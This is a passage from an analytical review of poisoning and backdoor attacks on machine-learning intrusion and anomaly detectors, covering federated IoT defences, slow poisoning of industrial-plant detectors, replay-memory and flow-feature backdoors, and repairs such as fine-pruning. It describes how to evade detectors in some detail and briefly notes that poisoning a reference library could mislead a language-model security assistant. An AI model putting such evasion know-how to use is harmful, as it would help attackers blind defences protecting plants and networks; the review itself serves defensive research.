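The older methods clearly help. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score, so the table doesn't show how many attacks went undetected. The stability of the figures is also unclear, because Alkazaz describes them as averages over five runs but elsewhere leaves testing with several random seeds to future work.

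FedSecure first discards updates that lie outside the main cluster. It then gives each remaining client a trust weight based on how closely the direction of its update matches the consensus. The weight is proportional to e^(2c), where c is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A client with a similarity of 0.9 gets about four times the weight of one with 0.2.

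FedSecure's server also picks only ten of the 100 clients in each round, so attackers can form a majority of those ten even when they make up fewer than half of all clients. If the choice is random, this happens in about 4% of rounds with 30 malicious clients and about 15% with 40, or around 30 of the 200 training rounds. In those rounds, a filter that keeps the largest cluster of updates could discard the honest ones.

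*Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Learning for Robust Anomaly Detection in Distributed Security Sensing* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also weights clients by trust, but uses financial security data instead of IoT traffic. The method's F1 score was 88.83% in the main test, 86.73% with 20% malicious clients and 83.91% with 30%.

### Testing each model before accepting it

A server that has some labelled traffic of its own can test every model it receives. *WeiDetect* (Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues, 2025) computes each model's F1 score on a validation set, fits a Weibull distribution to the scores, and keeps a fixed number of models with the highest cumulative probabilities. Because cumulative probability always rises with the score, ranking the models by score would keep the same ones. The defence's results therefore seem to come from the validation data rather than the Weibull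 distribution.

Three of 20 participants were malicious, and they slightly altered examples of one class of traffic without changing the labels. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the detector recognised only 3.6% of that class under plain averaging, down from 76.1%, and 74.6% under WeiDetect. With 30% poisoned, it recognised none of that class under Krum or Multi-Krum.

The overall F1 score under plain averaging was still about 76%, compared with nearly 90% without an attack. As with a single poisoned detector, the overall score can stay fairly high even when the detector no longer recognizes an entire class.

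The four classes in that dataset are Tor, non-Tor, VPN and non-VPN traffic. (Tor and VPNs hide a user's identity or location.) The other dataset lists only types of attack. Neither experiment had a benign class in the usual sense, so the figures do not show how many attacks passed as benign, and a misclassified attack may still have raised an alarm.

The Mirai attack on DÏoT would also be hard to catch with validation, because the poisoned model classified all benign traffic correctly and would get a perfect score on benign validation data. To detect the poisoning, the server would need recordings of the malware that the attacker wants to hide, but DÏoT uses anomaly detection to catch malware that nobody has recorded yet. WeiDetect's validation set contains only examples that a model classified correctly with over 90% confidence, so a participant whose model fails only on difficult attacks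 could still score well.

### Comparing the inner layers

*PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026) needs no validation data. It takes the second-to-last layer of each model, where the neural network has reduced its input to a few features, and compresses it with an autoencoder. It then measures how similar the result is to the same layer of the previous shared model, sorts the models into two groups by their similarity scores, and averages only the models in the larger group.

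They tested it with 20 participants on Edge-IIoTset and a general dataset of network attacks. In one test with eight malicious participants, the honest models mostly had similarity scores above 0.8 and the malicious ones below 0.6. With uneven data and 40% of participants flipping all their labels, the system scored 0.88 on Edge-IIoTset, compared with 0.37 with no defence.

Two earlier defences that also compare inner layers, FLARE and FedCC, scored 0.84 and 0.85 in the same test, so PenTiDef's advantage over them is modest. FLARE did better than PenTiDef in some other tests, including one with 40% attackers on the general dataset, where it scored 0.92 against 0.89.

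When the previous shared model is the reference, any poison that gets through in the early rounds shifts that reference, and later poisoned models will resemble it more closely. Slow poisoning of a single retrained detector exploits the same weakness.

### Why unusual homes look like attackers

All the filters that compare updates rely on honest participants sending similar ones. But homes contain different devices, and people use them differently. If nine gateways mostly carry camera traffic and a tenth serves a kettle and a water sensor, the tenth gateway's update will differ from the others and look like an attempt to poison the model, even though it is honest.

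Alkazaz measured how defenses affect detection when there are no attackers. When the data was extremely uneven across clients, plain averaging had an F1 score of 0.743 and Krum only 0.64, because Krum rejected honest clients whose traffic was different. FedSecure reached 0.842 by reducing the influence of unusual clients more gently. With the same uneven data and 40% malicious clients, FedSecure's score fell to 0.70 and Krum's to 0.43.

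Sorting models into two groups has a similar drawback. It always produces two groups, even when every participant is honest. The server would still discard the smaller one, which probably contains the models from the most unusual homes.

Filtering out unusual updates can also make the detector miss attacks. If one site is the first to record a new kind of attack and label it correctly, its update will differ from all the others, and a strict filter will discard the only information about that attack.

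DÏoT reduces the problem by training a separate model for each type of device, so a gateway contributes to the kettle model only if it has a kettle. But honest models of the same device still differed enough to hide the Mirai poison at a 20% rate.

### Privacy that blocks inspection

Federated learning keeps raw traffic local, but a model update can still leak information about the data used to compute it. Phan and colleagues list attacks that infer whether a particular record was in a participant's training data, or reconstruct some of the data. Secure aggregation addresses this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server.

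A common version uses masks that cancel out. Suppose gateways A, B and C want to add up the values 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Let the numbers be 4 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 1 for B and C:

- A sends 0.2 + 4 + 7 = 11.2
- B sends 0.3 − 4 + 1 = −2.7
- C sends 5.0 − 7 − 1 = −3.0

The total is still 5.5, the sum of the original values. But the three numbers that arrive don't reveal who sent the 5.0, and C now looks very similar to B.

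This rules out the median, trimmed mean and Krum in their ordinary forms, along with clustering, validation scores for each participant and comparisons of inner layers, because they all need the individual updates. The server can still test the combined model and reject a bad round, but it can't tell which participant caused the problem.

Some systems compromise between keeping updates private and inspecting them. PenTiDef's participants add random noise to their updates before sending them, which protects some private detail but leaves each update open to inspection. Phan and colleagues call their whole procedure "secure aggregation", although it doesn't hide individual updates as masks do. They also describe an earlier system, ShieldFL, which compares encrypted updates but requires so much computation that it is hard to use on a large scale.

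If an attacker controls only devices, the gateways are still honest and have full access to their own traffic, so they can also filter it before training. Masking the updates afterwards doesn't interfere with the filtering. Nguyen and colleagues propose this as one of three directions for future work, along with better checks on the server and detectors that notice smaller amounts of malicious traffic. Local filtering stops working if the attacker takes over the gateway. The DÏoT paper points out that a malicious customer has physical access to their home gateway.

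### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed attack may fail against an attacker who knows about it. Attackers can lower their poisoning rate, copy the statistics of honest updates, or avoid changing whatever the server measures. Tests of these defences differ a lot in how far they account for such adaptation.

| Study | Defence | Attacks in the test | Did the attacker adapt to this defence? |
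|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Clustering of models | Mirai traffic at several rates | Yes, by lowering the rate, and the defence failed |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Clipping and noise | The same | No, but the defence failed anyway |
| Sameera K. M. and colleagues | Validation scores | Altered examples, label flipping | No |
| Alkazaz | Clustering and trust weights | Label flipping, a backdoor, random noise | No |
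| Phan and colleagues | Comparison of inner layers | Six kinds, including attacks designed to beat Krum and the median | No |

The attacks on Krum and the median are each designed around how the method works. Krum adopts a single participant's model as the shared model, so malicious participants make their models look ordinary enough for Krum to select one. The attacker then controls the whole shared model for that round. Against the median, malicious participants choose values just outside the honest range to push the result in the wrong direction. Phan and colleagues tested PenTiDef against both attacks, but it uses neither Krum nor the median, so its good scores are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who targets its similarity check. They write that its resistance to highly adaptive or cooperating attackers still needs study.

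Sameera K. M. and colleagues let their attackers tailor poisoned examples to the current shared model, keeping only those it misclassified. But the attackers did not try to score well on the server's validation set. An attacker who tried to do so might train normally on everything except the traffic to be hidden. The validation score would then drop only if the validation set contained enough of that traffic.

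Of the defences in the table, only the 2020 clustering defence was tested against an attacker who adapted to it. The attacker defeated it by cutting the poisoned data rate from 30% to 20%.

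## 2020 to 2026: detectors that keep retraining on live data

A patient attacker can also get past a single detector that retrains on its own live data. Retraining is hard to avoid because of concept drift, the change over time in what normal data looks like. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites two recordings made at different times on the same industrial testbed. The system had changed so much between them that a detector trained on old data could become useless until it was retrained.

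A sensible precaution is to retrain only on data that raised no alarm. This keeps out crude poisoning attempts but didn't stop the boiling-frog attacks on backbone networks, because the filter used the same model the attacker was gradually changing.

It was less clear whether such slow poisoning would work in an industrial plant, where sensor readings are physically related. If water flows into a tank and none leaves, the level has to rise, so a detector that has learned this should flag a single sensor whose readings conflict with the others. One research group tested the idea three times between 2020 and 2022, and its conclusions changed considerably.

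### How the detector decides

A plant's sensors send readings to a controller, a small computer that runs the pumps and valves. The group's detector receives the same readings. Like Kitsune, it uses an autoencoder, but this one rebuilds short sequences of readings from several sensors.

For each moment t, the detector takes the largest error among all the sensors j, where x is the real reading and x′ the rebuilt one:

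rₜ = maxⱼ |xₜⱼ − x′ₜⱼ|

It raises an alarm only if this error exceeds a threshold τ at every moment in a window of recent readings. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the errors in a window of five are 0.31, 0.28, 0.19, 0.35 and 0.40. The detector raises no alarm because 0.19 is below the threshold. This rule prevents false alarms from brief spikes, but it also lets an attacker avoid an alarm by getting just one error per window below the threshold.

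The researchers scaled each sensor's normal readings to a range of width 1, so a threshold of 0.2 allows an error of a fifth of the normal range.

Their attacker controls one sensor and sends the same false readings to the controller and the detector. For example, the sensor might report a low level in a full tank, so the controller keeps pumping until the tank overflows. The attacker knows the detector's model and when it will retrain, but can't break into the network behind the controller to send the detector different readings.

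### February 2020: resilient to all ten attacks

In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), Kravchik and Shabtai used data from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore. The dataset records 51 readings and equipment states every second over seven normal days and four days that included 36 attacks. They picked ten attacks that falsified a sensor and that their detector could model reasonably well.

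None of the ten attacks could be hidden at full size. Most of the false readings were far outside anything in the training data. In one attack, a water-level sensor reported 1.814 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1.0.

The researchers then made the attacks smaller, and four of the ten now got through, at between 34% and 70% of their recorded size. One of these four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold of 0.2. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.1, neither poisoning method could hide it. The other three failed when the detector modelled four signals instead of two.

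Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated". They thought the physical links between readings were a likely reason. Another possible reason was that the network had few parameters, so an attacker could hardly change its response to one input without worsening its response to normal data.

### December 2020: most attacks succeed

Ten months later, the same two researchers posted the paper that appeared in 2021, written with Battista Biggio, who had worked on the early attacks against support vector machines. They tested seven of the earlier ten attacks, all on water-level sensors, and hid most of them from the detector.

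They compared two ways of choosing the poisoned readings. The simpler one, interpolation, moves in steps from a normal signal towards the planned attack. If a step would raise an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller one. Otherwise, the detector retrains on that step and the attacker continues from there.

The other method uses gradients. Like the attacks on support vector machines, it treats poisoning as a two-level problem. It works backwards through training to estimate how a small change in the poison would alter the trained detector's response to the attack. This takes nearly twice as long per step. Both methods also have to avoid triggering alarms on normal data, since that would attract attention.

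The results depended on the sequence length, meaning how many consecutive readings the autoencoder rebuilds together. The medians below cover only the successful attacks.

| Sequence length | Attacks hidden by interpolation | Median poisoned samples | Attacks hidden by the gradient method | Median poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 2.5 | 5 of 7 | 4 |
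| 20 | 6 of 7 | 8.5 | 5 of 7 | 9 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 17 | 4 of 7 | 9.5 |

Each "sample" is a long stretch of readings covering at least one full cycle of the signal, such as a tank filling and emptying. The hardest successful attack required 39 samples.

The table gives results for four attacks at a threshold of 0.2 and three at 0.1. Two of those three changed the reading gradually. At 0.2, these two had needed only one or two samples at any sequence length, but at 0.1, one of them failed completely for sequences of 10 or more.

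The gradient method did better on artificial signals but not on the water data. Kravchik and colleagues think its small steps suit signals that depend closely on each other, while larger steps work better for real sensors, whose readings are less closely related.

The detectors still showed some inherent robustness. On artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poison as original training data. Injecting that much takes longer, which gives operators more time to notice the attack, and natural changes in the plant may undo its effect.

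### Why the result reversed

The 2021 paper doesn't mention the earlier one, so the explanation has to come from comparing the two set-ups.

The attacks differed, even where they had the same numbers. In February, the researchers used the recorded attacks, which included the false readings but not the true values behind them. In December, they applied similar changes to clean data. These false readings differed from the true ones by at most the width of the normal range, and the attacker knew the exact starting point.

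The number of sensors doesn't explain the reversal. Going from two signals to four had stopped three attacks in February, but the December detectors modelled three or four signals and were still easy to poison.

The way the researchers scaled the readings may matter more. The last layer of the December network can only output values between −1 and 1, and they scaled normal readings to between −0.5 and 0.5, which left room on both sides. In February, they had scaled them to between 0 and 1. Both papers took their network from the same earlier design, so the February network may have had the same last layer. If so, it couldn't output more than 1, the top of its normal range, and no amount of poisoning would have brought its output close to a reading of 1.814.

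The February results fit this explanation fairly well, though it remains a guess because neither paper tests it. At least three of the four attacks that worked at a reduced size lowered the reading, and the network would still have had room in that direction. On artificial signals, the attackers in the February paper couldn't hide any significant attack above the signal's normal peak, whereas those in the December paper could hide rises of 0.3 to 0.5.

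The two results are therefore compatible. The detectors resisted attacks that sent readings far outside the normal range, but a sensor can cause an overflow by reporting a low but normal level at the wrong time. The December experiments suggest that poisoning can hide this kind of attack when the threshold is loose.

### Lower thresholds and longer sequences

A lower threshold helps the defender because the final attack has to look more normal and each poisoned reading can move the detector less. Suppose the planned attack differs from the detector's expected reading by 0.4, the attacker always sends poisoned readings exactly at the threshold, and each retraining moves the expected reading halfway towards them.

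| Threshold | Shift per retraining | Retrainings before the attack passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 14 |

Halving the threshold more than doubles the attacker's work. This invented example leaves out the clean data, which pulls the detector back towards normal at every retraining. Once the permitted steps are small enough, the clean data probably cancels them out, which would help explain why some attacks failed completely in the experiments. Kravchik and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for one of the water-plant attacks and found that each sequence length had a minimum threshold below which poisoning never succeeded.

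In the paper's tests on the SWaT data, the threshold could be as low as 0.05 without any false alarms, although lowering it usually causes more of them. The default of 0.2 was four times as high, so the attack's high success rate partly reflects a setting that the plant's owner didn't need to use.

A threshold that works on a few days of recordings may be too tight for a plant that changes over months. If normal readings drift by 0.08 between retrainings, a threshold of 0.05 would raise alarms on harmless data. The detector would then leave that data out of its training and never adapt to the drift. Retraining more often would keep each change smaller but give an attacker more rounds in which to poison the training data.

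Longer sequences probably help because the false readings have to fit with more of the readings around them. Each reading also appears in many overlapping sequences, so changing it affects many of the detector's predictions. Across all the attacks in the dataset, the average F1 score fell slightly, from 0.846 for single readings to 0.824 for sequences of 40. F1 alone doesn't show how many extra false alarms the longer sequences caused.

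The researchers also ran two detectors side by side, with sequence lengths of 2 and 22, where either could raise an alarm. On artificial signals, hiding an attack of size 0.5 took 8 poisoned samples against the short-sequence detector and 5 against the long-sequence one, but 62 against the pair. Hiding an attack of size 0.4 took 5 and 3 samples against the single detectors, and only 12 against the pair. However, the pair also raises every false alarm that either detector would raise alone.

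### When the attacker knows less

All these attackers knew the detector completely. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) used artificial signals to test attackers who lacked parts of that knowledge.

In one test, the attacker had the right model but wrongly assumed how it updated its weights during training. The gradient method had worked in 16 of 30 settings when the assumption was correct. The same poison still worked in 13 of those 16 with one alternative training method and in 9 with another. (The text of the paper gives lower success rates, 40% and 28%, because it counts 32 original successes, but its table shows 16.)

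When the attacker guessed the wrong sequence length, poison designed for short sequences usually still worked on detectors that used longer ones, but poison designed for long sequences mostly failed on detectors that used shorter ones. This seems to weaken the case for long sequences as a defence, although the detector in these tests received all the poison at once without checking whether each sample would have raised an alarm, a check that a real attacker would have to pass.

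Poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a different type of neural network. It reduced that network's errors by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack. Keeping the type of model secret could therefore help, though an attacker might overcome this by adding more poison.

### A chemical plant that reacts

Unlike a recording, a real plant responds to false readings. If a sensor reports too much flow, the controller closes a valve, which changes pressures and levels elsewhere. Those changes might reveal the poisoning.

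The 2022 study tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 20 automatic controllers. The attacker wanted to trigger a safety shutdown that appeared to start somewhere other than the falsified sensor.

In one of the four attacks, the sensor overstated the flow of liquid out of a separator for almost three hours. The controller closed the valve to compensate, and liquid built up behind it. When the false readings stopped, the measured flow was far too low, so the controller opened the valve. The liquid rushed into the next vessel, which overfilled and shut the plant down.

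Poisoning this plant's live data was much harder than poisoning recorded data. The same attack could succeed or fail depending on when it started. After poisoning, smaller false readings were enough to shut down the plant, so the attacker risked ending the campaign too early. The poisoned data also disturbed other signals, which set off the detector.

For each attack, Kravchik and colleagues trained two extra models, one to predict how the remaining signals would respond to the poison and one to predict whether the plant would shut down. The gradient method was too erratic, so they used only interpolation.

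| False reading | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated supply of one ingredient | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| Overstated flow out of the separator | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| Understated flow out of the separator | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| Fixed value for the same flow | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful as an early warning.

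So a plant's reactions make poisoning harder but don't prevent it. The attacker in this study could practise on an exact copy of the plant as often as necessary, and the shutdown predictors relied on hundreds or thousands of trial runs. Few real attackers could do this, and those who could would probably be states or insiders. Kravchik and colleagues point out that state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial systems. They tested their defences only on the SWaT recordings and artificial signals, so their results don't show whether a threshold of 0.05 would have protected the simulated plant.

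### Slow drift in greenhouses

*Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) lists a similar danger, "baseline drift poisoning", for commercial greenhouses and indoor farms. It catalogues possible threats to a monitoring platform that runs at more than 30 sites in the United States and uses autoencoders to check sensor data.

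Several features of the platform would help an attacker. Nine of the ten protocols that connect its sensors and equipment have no authentication or encryption. The platform also copies what it has learned about normal conditions from one site to others, so a poisoned baseline could spread to greenhouses the attacker never touched.

Greenhouse conditions change with the seasons and the crop, which might make a slow false drift hard to recognise. Vakhnovskyi estimates that manipulated humidity can cause outbreaks of plant disease within 48 to 72 hours. For this attack to work, a poisoned detector would have to accept the false readings for that long. But some crops whose roots hang in mist can die within minutes if irrigation stops, so an attacker targeting them might have little need to hide.

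### Poisoning a detector's memory

A neural network that classifies traffic tends to forget older attacks if it retrains only on the newest ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on all recorded data would prevent this, but the data keeps growing. A common compromise is to store a small share of the old examples in a replay memory and mix them into each update.

In August 2026, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues tested a classifier that learned benign traffic and seven kinds of attack in four stages (*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*). They used CICIDS2017, a dataset of general network traffic rather than IoT traffic. The classifier's final accuracy was 0.5% without a memory of past examples and over 99% with a memory that kept 1% of the examples of each class.

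They then assumed that an attacker could edit the memory, and they gave every stored example a wrong label, which cut accuracy to 0.53%. The paper calls this a poisoning rate of 1%, but 1% is the size of the memory, not the share of its labels that were changed.

The errors in this result are mainly false alarms. About 77% of the test flows were benign, so at an overall accuracy of 0.53% the classifier must have flagged at least 99.3% of the benign flows as attacks. Ariffin and colleagues don't report how many attacks the classifier labeled benign. They note that anyone monitoring the accuracy would notice the failure at once.

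The accuracy was almost the same as without any memory. The two attack types in the last stage made up 0.52% of the test set, so the classifier probably recognised little besides those two, which it had just learned from correctly labelled data.

The test's design made the damage worse. Benign traffic appeared only in the first stage, so after that the classifier's only benign examples came from the poisoned memory. A detector in real use sees benign traffic every day. The researchers criticise other studies for ignoring this and propose a more realistic test, but they didn't try the poisoning in it. Fresh benign examples would probably have prevented some of the false alarms.

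A more careful attacker might relabel as benign only one kind of attack in the detector's memory. The detector would then relearn the error at every update, while its overall accuracy hardly changed. The memory therefore needs at least as much protection as the model. It is small enough that operators could, for example, keep a protected copy and compare the two before each update.

Language-model assistants that explain IoT security alerts and suggest responses can have a similar weakness, because some rely on a reference library of known attacks. An attacker who can edit that library could make the assistant confuse one attack with another or recommend a useless fix. The detector would still raise its alarm, but the analyst might respond badly. Restoring the original documents would remove this kind of poisoning, since it doesn't change the model's weights.

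### Learning from every flow

Some detectors update after each new flow or small batch rather than on a schedule, which leaves little time to inspect the data first. *Online AutoML*, from October 2026, tested five such learners on IoTID20, a dataset of IoT traffic. All five build decision trees, and three combine the votes of several trees.

When the attacker flipped 40% of the labels, the accuracy of two of the voting models fell from 89.8% to 19.1% and from 93.6% to 28.6%. The third model's accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 83.9%. Voting did much worse here than the earlier tests of random forests would suggest. The constant updating may be responsible, since a model that adapts quickly to new data also adapts quickly to false labels.

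The two single-tree models stayed at 94.2% accuracy, probably because they had been giving every flow the more common answer even before the poisoning. Their steady score therefore doesn't show that they resisted the attack. A model that gives every flow the same answer has an accuracy equal to the share of flows for which that answer is correct, and an average precision equal to the square of that share. The square of 0.942 is 0.887, and the reported precision was 0.888. When the attacker flipped all the labels, the two models switched to the other answer and scored 5.8%.

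The paper's "recall" equals accuracy in every row, so it isn't the share of attacks the detector caught. The study therefore doesn't show how many attacks the detector missed because of the poisoning.

One model scored 0.906 with adversarial training when every label was false, partly because the defence adds a second version of each batch, corrupted in the same way as the attack. When there are only two classes, flipping the false labels again restores the correct ones. On clean data, the defence added false labels instead, and the same model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 11.2%.

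The researchers also ran drift detectors, which watch for changes in a model's errors and can signal when it should adapt. None of the alarms during the label-flipping tests coincided with a poisoned example. When the attacker added random noise to the features instead, one model set off 24 alarms, and only one of them coincided with a poisoned example. Another model set off 13 alarms with no poisoning. A false alarm can also do harm if it makes the intrusion detector discard what it has learned and retrain from scratch on data that the attacker is still poisoning.

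## 2019 to 2026: hidden triggers that blind a detector to chosen traffic

Mislabelling every example in a replay memory ruins the detector so badly that its owner is bound to notice. Ariffin and colleagues also tried a less noticeable attack on the same memory. They added a timing pattern to some of the stored examples and labelled those examples benign, so that the detector would learn to treat the pattern as a sign of harmless traffic. In six of nine measurements, at least 95% of the attacks that carried the pattern passed as benign. The other three rates were above 100%, which is impossible and reflects a flaw in how the researchers estimated them.

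Overall accuracy slipped only from 99.95% to 99.92% when the memory kept 1% of the examples. It fell to 97.76% when the memory kept 10%, but that drop is probably an artefact of the evaluation script, which left attacks with the pattern in the test set. The detector missed roughly 4,900 of these attacks, which alone would lower accuracy by about 2.2 points in a test set of 227,723 flows. The detector apparently handled ordinary traffic as well as before.

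### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

When an attacker flips labels, the detector starts to miss attacks that a correctly labelled test set may well contain. A backdoored detector still catches those attacks, and a small formula shows why. Suppose the detector computes a score f(x) from a flow's usual features and raises an alarm if the score is above zero. Let z be 1 if the flow contains the attacker's pattern and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the weight that the detector has learned to give the pattern:

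score = f(x) − wz

In ordinary traffic z is always 0, so the score is f(x) for any value of w. Tests on such traffic therefore cannot distinguish a clean detector with w = 0 from a backdoored one with w = 5. In the backdoored detector, a flood with f(x) = 3 normally raises an alarm, but adding the pattern lowers its score to −2 and the flood passes.

The model learns w from the examples in which z is 1. If the attacker can change labels, those examples can be real attacks marked as benign, and the model can fit them only by making w large. A clean-label attacker has to put the pattern into benign traffic. The pattern still helps the model classify that traffic, since every example that contains it is benign, but the other features are mostly enough without it. Clean-label backdoors therefore tend to need more poisoned examples.

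*Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl and colleagues, 2019), an early study of backdoored flow detectors, assumed that the attacker was a company that trained and sold the detectors and built in a way past them, for profit or at a government's request. The trigger was a slight irregularity in a packet-header field that rarely varies within a benign connection. A neural network and a random forest, trained on two general datasets, classified 99.8% to 100% of attacks containing the trigger as benign. Recall on attacks without the trigger was 83% to 85% on one dataset and 99% on the other, similar to earlier results for detectors without a backdoor.

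### Adding traffic without erasing any

Crafted poison is harder to use on network traffic than on images because a flow's features depend on one another. The attacker can only raise counts and totals, because they can make a device they control send more but can't take back what other machines have already sent. For example, they can turn 40 connections in half a minute into 50, but not into 30. They must also be able to reproduce the trigger pattern later in the malicious traffic without breaking the attack.

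Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, kept to these limits and allowed no label changes. Their attacker added connections to benign traffic and had a small amount of labelled data similar to the defender's. The main experiment used recordings of the Neris botnet on a university network. Each training point summarised the connections of one internal machine on one port over 30 seconds.

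In the better runs against gradient boosting, poisoning 0.1% of the training points gave an attack success rate of up to 70%, and poisoning 1% gave 95%. F1 changed by less than 0.037 on average across the experiments. Members of the same team repeated the attack in 2024. Averaged over two ways of choosing which features to exploit, the success rate was 51% with 0.1% of the points poisoned and 88% with 1%.

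The neural network was more resistant, with a success rate of about 0.7 for the standard trigger. A trigger designed to blend in with normal traffic did at least as well, but the team observed that it also tended to fool the network without any poisoning, so part of its success is due to evasion rather than a backdoor.

The attack succeeded much less often when the detector learned its own features. In this test, an autoencoder compressed the traffic and a neural network then classified the compressed version.

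| Poisoned share of training points | Attack success rate with learned features |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.013 |
| 1% | 0.066 |
| 2% | 0.166 |
| 5% | 0.406 |
| 10% | 0.634 |

The autoencoder trains without labels and keeps whatever helps it rebuild the traffic, so it may blur the details that the attacker relies on. But the test also replaced the 30-second windows with blocks of 100 connections, which may explain some of the difference. An attacker who could poison a tenth of the data would still succeed more than half the time.

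Severi and colleagues then tested whether a defender could detect the poisoned points. They trained an isolation forest on clean data and ran it on data with 1% poison. Its F1 score for finding the poisoned points was between 0.012 and 0.019. If 1% of the points it examined were poisoned, flagging every point would have scored 0.02.

Their other check is less informative. They measured how far the poisoned training data differed from the clean training data, on a scale where 0 means identical. The difference was smaller than the 0.24 between the clean training and test data. But if 1% of a dataset's records are poison, this measure can't exceed about 0.07, even if those records look like nothing else in the dataset, so a defender who compares whole datasets would probably miss crude poison too.

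### One device out of nine

The botnet recordings come from ordinary computers. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *PCAP-Backdoor*, attacked IoT and industrial intrusion detectors that use Kitsune's 115 traffic statistics. Their attacker also contributes only benign traffic, usually from just one of the nine IoT devices, and doesn't know what kind of model the defender will train.

With 2% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was between 0.72 and 0.98 for every kind of attack except Mirai, where it was 0.39. Chathoth and Lee suspect that the Mirai recording was too small and had too many devices, so no single device contributed enough. In a test of several neural networks with 10% poisoned data, accuracy on traffic without the trigger stayed at 99% or higher.

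One infected device also helped to hide attacks launched from other devices. The detector learned the pattern from the infected device's benign traffic, then missed malicious traffic from the others when it carried the same pattern. On a small network of similar devices, one hijacked camera could easily supply a 2% share.

Chathoth and Lee tested a known defence called activation clustering, which takes all the traffic the model has classified as benign and sorts it into two groups based on activations in the neural network's last hidden layer. Triggered attacks are supposed to form their own group, but in this test they were scattered among the benign traffic.

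### Ten flows in a million

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, reported backdoors at far lower poisoning rates. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a general dataset with more than 80 features per flow, and a neural network with five hidden layers. The lowest rate in their abstract is 0.001% of the training data, or 10 flows per million.

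Spelter and colleagues don't say how many flows they trained on. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026) used a copy of the dataset with 1,048,576 rows, probably cut off by a spreadsheet's row limit like the copy of CICIoT2023. If Spelter and colleagues trained on 80% of a copy that size, 0.001% would be about eight flows.

The figures below are for brute-force attacks, in which someone tries password after password. The last column shows what remained after a repair called fine-pruning.

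| Poisoned share | Poisoned flows per million | Attack success rate | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.002% | 20 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 0.005% | 50 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At 10 flows per million, nearly three quarters of the brute-force attacks still raised an alarm. Fifty flows per million were enough to hide them all. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97% in the tests with two poisoned features.

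Timing features were the most vulnerable. Averaged over four kinds of attack, poisoning the total or longest gap between packets almost always succeeded at the lowest poisoning rates, while packet-rate features needed much more poisoned data. But two packet-rate features that were weak separately became highly effective when the researchers poisoned them together.

The poisoning rates of 0.1% in 2023 and 0.001% in 2026 aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that backdoors came to need a hundred times less poison. Severi and colleagues left every label unchanged, whereas Spelter and colleagues don't state whether they changed any. Changed labels would make such a low rate easier to explain, because a few attacks marked as benign force the model to learn the trigger.

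The studies also count poisoned data in different units. A poisoned point in the 2023 study may contain many connections, all of which the attacker's machine had to make or imitate, while Spelter and colleagues count single flows. They also appear to have edited individual features in the recorded flows, which isn't possible with real traffic. For example, packets per second is the packet count divided by the duration, so lengthening a connection must change at least one of the other two numbers. Someone who can edit a shared dataset before others download it could make such edits, but a hijacked camera could not.

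### Comparing the detector with a trusted copy

Spelter and colleagues focus mostly on finding a backdoor in a finished model. Their search changes one feature at a time in a sample of attacks and looks for the smallest change that makes the detector classify most of them as benign. This alone isn't enough to identify a backdoor, because small changes to one feature can also make a clean detector miss attacks. In one poisoned model, the feature that carried the trigger ranked only 21st, behind several timing features unrelated to the trigger.

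They therefore train a second model for comparison, by a technique called distillation. The second model has the same design and learns to reproduce the detector's normal behaviour from a small set of data that the defender trusts. The trigger doesn't occur in that set, so the copy has no chance to learn it. The defender runs the same search on both models and asks where they disagree. For each feature, let a be the difference in the size of the change needed and b the difference in the best success rate, each divided by the largest such difference for any feature. The suspicion score is

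(a + b + √(a² + b²)) / 3

The feature that had ranked 21st now ranked first, with a score of 0.986. In another test, the poisoned feature scored 1.070 and the next highest scored 0.667. In a third, the poisoned feature ranked second with 0.889, behind an unpoisoned feature with 0.914, so a defender would have to check more than the top-ranked feature.

A defender can use the score to decide which feature to suspect, but not to determine whether the model has a backdoor. Because of the division, some feature always has a = 1 and so scores at least 0.667, even if both models are clean and differ only by chance. The search also changes one feature at a time, so a trigger spread over several features may leave only a faint trace in each. Spelter and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report rankings only for single-feature triggers.

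Once the defender knows the trigger, they can repair the detector in two ways. One is to remove or correct the training flows that contain the trigger and train a new model from scratch. This requires the original data, and Spelter and colleagues report no measurements for this method. The other is fine-pruning, which disables the neurons that react most strongly to the trigger and then trains the network briefly on clean data it hasn't seen before.

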